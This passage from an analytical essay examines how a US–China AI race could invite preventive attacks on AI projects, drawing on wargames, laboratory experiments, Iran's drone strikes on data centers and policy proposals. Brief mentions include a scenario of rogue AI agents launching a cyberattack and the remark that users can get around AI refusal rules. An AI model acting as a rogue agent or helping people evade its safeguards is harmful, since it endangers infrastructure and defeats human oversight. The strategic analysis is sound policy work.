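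In the Two Moonshots scenario, participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Since participants disagreed about that advantage, the scenario must have left the size of the prize open. Their beliefs about it varied, which makes this the closest any of these exercises comes to a test of the prize's effect.

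It is still a weak test, because the participants came with their own beliefs. People who think the first country to reach AGI will dominate may also be more hawkish about China in general, in which case they would have recommended tougher measures whatever they thought about AGI. RAND could check this by telling half of the groups that intelligence agencies expect rivals to catch up within months, and the other half that the agencies expect the lead to be permanent.

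Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. None of its four runs involved a race to win, so it provides little evidence about the prize. Predd and colleagues report that participants found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could decide how to respond to other countries. A government that blamed a rival for a runaway program might retaliate even with nothing to gain by moving first.

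In all of these exercises, players risk little by attacking. Nobody dies if a player bombs a data center, and a two-hour game ends before the consequences play out. Players may therefore attack more readily than governments would, whichever explanation is correct.

### First-strike games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments use small amounts of real money and can change one condition at a time. In *Preemptive strike* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi paired strangers and gave each person a button that would take a large sum from the other, at a small cost to the presser. Pressing first also prevented the other from pressing. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

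Nobody could profit from pressing the button, so there was no prize. The only financial reason to press it was fear that the other person would. People attacked much more often in this game than in one where only one of the two had a button and so had nothing to fear.

This supports Schelling's worry about the fear of surprise attack, but it is weaker evidence about governments, which can reassure each other and could not destroy each other's means of retaliation by pressing a button.

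Other experiments vary how long the gains from winning last, which is part of the prize. Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) had people repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. When play was more likely to continue, they more often ended up with outcomes that left the pair worse off. Powell's model predicts this when the benefits last longer.

In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2014), Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas found that people chose conflict over settlement more often when the future mattered more. This is because a settlement without trust requires both sides to keep paying for weapons, while a decisive fight can end the need for them.

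Suppose two players split 20 equally each round, and each spends 3 a round on weapons to protect its half. A fight costs each of them 12, and the winner gets all 20 in every later round without needing weapons. With n rounds left, a player can expect 7n from settling and 10n − 12 from an even fight, so settling is better with fewer than four rounds left and fighting is better with more than four.

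These experiments support the two explanations separately. Simunovic and her colleagues varied whether each player had to fear an attack and offered no prize, while the other two experiments varied how long the gains lasted. The experiment on unsafe development described earlier varied neither, because its players could not attack each other.

One experiment could vary both the prize and the first-strike gain. The table is based on Fearon's condition for peace, with the combined costs of fighting set at 40.

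| Prize V | First-strike gain | Gain × V | Can a bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | No |

If the condition describes how people behave, attacks should be concentrated in the last row. If fear of being second is enough by itself, attacks should also be common in the second row. Many attacks in the third row would suggest that a large prize tempts people to fight even when they lose nothing by waiting. Even a clear result would not show how leaders would act if a mistake could destroy their country.

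### Years of exposure without an attack

Large data centers have stood above ground in known places for years, but there appears to be no publicly documented case of a state attacking a rival's frontier AI project to stop it.

A secret attack on an AI project might not have come to light. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program before outsiders discovered it in 2010, and a company whose training run kept failing might similarly blame its own engineers. But open strikes on AI projects would be hard to hide, so their absence seems real.

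Four years without an attack is only modest evidence against the idea that an easy target is enough to invite attack. If that idea implied a 20 percent chance of an attack each year, four quiet years would still happen 41 percent of the time. Someone who initially gave the idea a 50 percent chance of being right, and who thought the alternative guaranteed calm, should lower that chance only to 29 percent.

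The calm also doesn't show that governments expect a small prize. In the attack rule, a state attacks if q × r × L is greater than K, so a low r, a low L or a high K could explain why nobody has attacked. The table keeps q, the chance that an attack would work, at 0.8 throughout.

| Why nobody attacks | r | L | Expected loss prevented | K | What could end the calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments expect a small prize | 0.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 10 | Evidence that a lead would be decisive |
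| Governments fear nuclear retaliation | 0.5 | 80 | 32 | 100 | A way to attack that seems unlikely to lead to nuclear war |
| Governments do not believe AGI is coming | 0.02 | 80 | 1.3 | 10 | A breakthrough that changes their minds |

All three rows predict no attack so far, but they differ in how long the calm should last. If governments are holding back because they doubt that AGI is coming, one impressive system could change that within weeks, whereas nuclear deterrence would still restrain them once they were convinced.

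A frontier project in a country without nuclear weapons would help distinguish between these explanations, because an attacker would have less retaliation to fear. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and it comes close to this case. But an American project abroad still has some American protection, so even if no one attacked the campus, it would be hard to tell why.

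### Iran's strikes on commercial data centers

States have attacked data centers for other reasons. On March 1, 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran launched drones at data centers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a site in Bahrain, damaging it (Fortune 2026). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region. According to Kahn, these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers.

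Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centers supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. It is doubtful that any of that work ran in the Gulf. Researchers at the law and policy journal Just Security, cited in a Georgia Tech analysis, noted that American rules require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on its bases unless they have special authorization.

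Iran later cited revenge as a motive too. On March 31, state media threatened Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American technology companies by name, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. Two days later, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to "the killing of Iranians", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres in Dubai and Bahrain* (2026). NDTV adds that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran in March.

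None of these statements mentions preventing the United States from reaching AGI. The sites were commercial cloud facilities, and destroying them would have done little to slow American model training. The strikes are therefore not evidence that a large prize provokes attack.

They do show how ease of attack affects the choice of targets once a war has started. The Gulf sites were within range of cheap drones, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the *Financial Times* that destroying some of a data center's cooling units could take it offline. Iran was already under bombardment, so hitting a data center added little to the retaliation it could expect. Most of K in the attack rule had already been incurred, as would be the case in a war over Taiwan.

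### The Chinese ship and the false report

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. Ten days later, Sam Biddle of The Intercept retold the story in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), which criticizes the AI industry for being too busy with imaginary disasters to notice a real one.

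Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller account of CNN's findings:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the format of a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
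4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

Many outlets repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN, so their reports add no confirmation. CNN's sources were anonymous. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the planned interception to four sources, but the boarding plan and the aircraft already in the air to two each. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

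One of CNN's sources said the incident "almost started a war." That is possible, but a similar dispute in 1993 ended without fighting. The United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was angry, and the intelligence was wrong, although no chatbot was involved. A forced boarding by armed troops during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the crew had resisted.

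Error was the main cause of the 2026 incident. Nobody was trying to win or stop a race to AGI. If the account is accurate, the error made officials fear a future weapon, presumably Iran's. A false report can therefore create as strong a motive for preventive action as a true one. Ease of attack may have contributed, since the navy could stop a cargo ship at little apparent risk, and officials have limited time to check a report about a moving ship.

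Rivalry over AI may have contributed indirectly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give AI to about three million military and civilian staff. Ynetnews reports that the strategy was partly a response to concern that the United States could fall behind China. No published evidence connects the analyst's shortcut to that strategy. But Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN that agencies use different AI tools under different safety rules, and that the government has no common standard for checking what the tools produce.

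## Hardening targets or shrinking the prize

After Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, governments may want to protect the sites where companies train AI. Protecting them is the obvious remedy if the rivalry is dangerous because attacks are easy. If the danger comes from the size of the prize, governments should instead make losing the race less harmful.

The remedies change different terms of the attack rule, q × r × L > K, where q is the chance that an attack works, r is the chance of a decisive rival lead, L is the loss from that lead, and K is the cost of attacking.

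| Measure | Intended effect | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bury, disperse and duplicate data centers | Lowers q and raises K | The leader can pull further ahead, which raises r and L |
| Guard model weights more strictly | Lowers q for cyberattacks | Followers cannot catch up by theft, which raises L |
| Make nuclear command systems safer | Lowers the gain from striking first | A rival may mistake the work for preparation for war |
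| Guarantee the loser a share of the gains | Lowers L | The winner may break its promise |
| Develop AI jointly or at an agreed pace | Lowers r | Inspections may expose secrets |

Safer command systems help whichever diagnosis is right. A government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis and less to fear from a rival's superintelligence. Protecting command systems also does not speed up anyone's AI development. In November 2024 Chinese and American leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests building on this agreement in talks about restraint. However, the agreement does not prevent hackers from disabling a command system.

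### Why a protected project can alarm a rival

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that a state can harden its AI industry by hiding and dispersing its facilities, strengthening them, defending them actively, and building spares. He compares these measures to the secure means of retaliation that kept the nuclear peace in the Cold War.

The comparison is imperfect because a data center that survives an attack can keep training more powerful models, while a missile submarine that survives brings its owner no closer to disarming the enemy. Resilience can also widen a lead indirectly. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, explores scenarios in which countries cope differently with AI accidents, and finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones.

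### Strict security for model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Guarding them strictly makes a cyberattack less likely to work, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it also gives a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing them more reason to use force.

Suppose r is 0.5 and the rival can choose between two kinds of attack:

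- A cyberattack costs the attacker 5 and works 40 percent of the time. Strict security cuts its chance of working to 10 percent.
- A missile strike costs the attacker 30 and works 80 percent of the time, with or without strict security.

Before the leader improves its security, a cyberattack is worthwhile if L is above 25, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 25 = 5. Afterwards, L must be above 100 for a cyberattack to be worthwhile, but only above 75 for a missile strike. Whether better security helps therefore depends on how much it raises L.

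| L before security | L after security | Best attack before | Best attack after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | None | None | Peace holds either way |
| 40 | 60 | Cyberattack | None | Steadier |
| 20 | 90 | None | Missile strike | Less steady |
| 60 | 90 | Cyberattack | Missile strike | A more violent attack |

With these numbers, security makes the rivalry more stable only if L was above 25 beforehand and stays below 75. It does the most harm in the third row, where the rival was calm because it could copy the leader's work.

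If protecting the buildings as well cut a missile strike's chance of working to 30 percent, such a strike would be worthwhile only if L were above 200. A rival expecting a loss of 90 would then have no worthwhile attack. But if the protected leader also became more likely to pull decisively ahead, raising r to 0.9, a cyberattack would be worthwhile whenever L was above about 56, so the rival would launch one.

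### Protection that takes time to build

A rival may attack before the leader has finished burying its data centers, even if it does not yet know whether it needs to.

Suppose a rival thinks L is equally likely to be 0 or 180, and would find out which within a year. Missile strikes have the same cost and chance of success as before, and r is still 0.5.

1. A strike today would prevent an average loss of 36 (0.8 × 0.5 × 90) at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 6.
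2. If the rival waits, it can strike only if L turns out to be 180. That strike would have a net gain of 42. Since there is an even chance that L will be 180, waiting is worth 21 on average, so the rival waits.
3. Now suppose the leader announces that it will bury its data centers within the year, cutting the chance that a strike works to 30 percent. A later strike would prevent a loss of at most 27 at a cost of 30, so waiting is worth nothing. The strike today still has a net gain of 6.

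This assumes that the leader would not win the race during the year. In that case, the announcement gives a patient rival a reason to attack.

The leader can reduce this danger by doing the work early, while its rival still doubts that superintelligence is near. With an average loss of 90, a strike today is worthwhile only if r is above about 42 percent. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden, profound strategic disadvantage, so this may be a relatively safe time to do it.

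RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) warns that committing to a strategy too early or too late rules out other options. It examines seven strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on unresolved assumptions. Protecting projects early is compatible with most of these strategies, but not with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable.

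### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which is meant to get the United States through the AI race without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons.

In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller compares the race to shooting rapids, where survival is a large part of the aim and the crew has limited control over the boat. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where it meant that a state was resilient enough not to have to respond to an attack immediately. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much harder to destroy, so leaders could wait in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want AI rivals to make a similar transition.

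The strategy's countermeasures reduce what the United States would lose if China gained a lead, so they make the prize smaller in American eyes. The other part of the strategy, protecting American AI projects, does not reassure China. Chinese leaders would be less afraid if China had effective countermeasures of its own. The United States therefore has some interest in China keeping a secure nuclear deterrent, although American planners may not welcome the idea. In the missile strike example, cutting China's expected loss from 90 to 60 would make an attack no longer worthwhile.

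*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, raises several objections to AGI Rideout. Beijing could read American hardening as preparation for a bid to dominate. If AI improved itself quickly, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. Frelinger and Mueller's plan also relies on spotting dangerous uses of AI in time to respond, even though they doubt that intelligence agencies can tell when a rival is close to AGI.

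The last objection is only partly right, because a new weapon usually has to be built and tested, which gives spies more to see than a model inside a data center does. This doesn't help much with cyberweapons, which a state can develop without visible tests.

### Promises not to trample a rival

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use its lead against them. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could do this even if it gained a decisive advantage. They present restraint as a way for the United States to protect itself from preventive war.

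They identify two obstacles. Penalties that matter today might mean little to a dominant state, as Delaney also argued. American leaders could also change, either because new people take office or because power changes those already in it.

The model assumes a government that would like to dominate its rival. It will keep a promise not to only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 100, a penalty of 20 makes no difference. Damage to the country's reputation may be too small a penalty, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

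Spending money up front does not prove good intentions either. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack, so it would spend just as much and then dominate its rival.

A rival may not believe even a government with good intentions. In Patell and Guest's model, p is the chance that the government becomes aggressive after gaining its advantage. The rival refrains from preventive war only if p is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss it would suffer from that aggression. If the cost is 10 and the loss is 80, p must be 12.5 percent or less.

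That condition assumes the United States is certain to gain a decisive advantage unless the rival goes to war, and that war is certain to prevent it. Uncertainty about either makes the rival easier to reassure. If r is 0.5 and an attack has a 40 percent chance of working, attacking is worthwhile only if p exceeds 62.5 percent. Patell and Guest likewise think restraint is much more feasible if adversaries are unsure about American capabilities and intentions.

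Hardening can make reassurance more difficult again. If it lowers q to 0.2 but raises r to 0.9 and the loss from being trampled to 200, the rival will attack when p is above about 28 percent.

Patell and Guest consider several commitments, from ordinary policies to mechanisms that depend on technology nobody has built.

| Commitment | How it would work | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Regular talks would give rivals evidence of American intentions | Words cost little, and intentions may change once the United States is dominant |
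| Sovereignty rules for AI | Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help trample another country | Users can often get around such rules, and an AI could help build a successor without them |
| More power for Congress | The president would have to consult Congress before a first strike | A 2014 bill covered only combat expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be much quicker |
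| Chips in escrow | The United States would use its chips remotely while another country held them and could destroy them if it broke its promise | The United States might seize the chips, and nobody knows how many would be enough |
| Active shields | Weapons would fire only in response to an attack | Either side might fool the sensors, and rivals would worry about other weapons |
| Automatic degradation | Detecting an American first strike would, for example, cut power to crucial military data centers | A rival might fake the evidence of a strike |

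They describe the last three as far outside what American policymakers would consider today. They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

Some of these commitments conflict with hardening. Chips in escrow reassure a rival only if someone else can destroy them, and chips held abroad could be as exposed as Amazon's were in the Gulf. Rivals would also need to check what American AI systems can do and that none are secret, but strict security is meant to keep foreigners away from those systems. The commitments can also cause alarm. For example, new rules for secret weapons designed by AI might suggest that such weapons are close.

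### Sharing the gains

A government can also shrink the prize by guaranteeing the loser a share. Suppose the winner would get 100 and the loser nothing. If the loser is guaranteed 30, the winner gets 70 and the prize, V, falls from 100 to 40. Under the spending rule, mV/4, two equal rivals with m = 1 would each cut their spending from 25 to 10. The laggard would also have less reason to attack. But the winner could break its promise, so the commitment problem remains.

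Sharing something now avoids that problem. A commentary in the NonZero Newsletter argues that China once had a reason not to invade Taiwan because war would probably disable factories that made advanced chips for China as well as the West. American export controls have mostly cut China off from the best chips, so it has less to lose if the factories stop. In the attack rule, sharing the chips raised K without relying on a promise about the future. The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much chips matter to Chinese leaders' thinking about Taiwan. Restoring access would also help China catch up in AI.

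Joint development would make sharing part of the project. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would create an international body to run most of the world's frontier computing power from a few secure facilities. This would concentrate computing power instead of dispersing it. States would have less reason to attack facilities they shared, but if the partnership broke down, whichever country hosted the facilities could seize them, and its rivals would know where to attack.

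### Pacing and inspection

Slowing the race carries risks too. Jim Mitre points out in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a crash program to build AGI might spur China to race, while a moratorium might let China or another country get ahead. An agreed pace would avoid both problems if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines when such an agreement can last. In its model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI companies. The states then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them builds AGI. Sytsma and Moon find that states need domestic oversight first, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. Whether the agreement is possible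 depends on the state that openness would harm more.

Inspections deter cheating less as AGI gets closer. Suppose a state gains 20 units by cheating secretly, but loses 5 units a month to its rival's response from the time the rival finds out until AGI arrives. If the rival finds out immediately, the state loses 50 units when AGI is ten months away, which is more than it gained, but only 15 when AGI is three months away, which leaves it better off for having cheated.

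Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend penalties that would still matter after AGI arrives, and advise governments to design them long before then. For example, a treaty could give a share of the gains only to states that had complied. They also recommend technology that lets a state prove it is complying without revealing its secrets, which would ease the conflict between inspection and strict security.

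### A strategy that combines the two

Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy, China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its whole society more resilient, including through better cybersecurity, protection for infrastructure, and preparation for operating when systems fail. Mazarr treats resilience as the center of the strategy, and expects the main danger to come from a growing number of separate threats, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen.

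He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither country would ever have a comprehensive advantage. If he is right, r is close to zero, so a promise not to attack is easy to keep and hardening does little to alarm a rival.

If superintelligence arrived suddenly, the parts of the strategy could work against each other. The laggard would be most tempted to break its promise not to attack just as the leader's protected projects were pulling away. Because the promise would cover only attacks on AI programs, it would also give the laggard no assurance about what the leader intended to do after winning. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change governments' calculations, but thinks his strategy could absorb some of the shock. To do that, the strategy would need to protect the leader's data centers and also assure the laggard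 that it could survive the leader's success.
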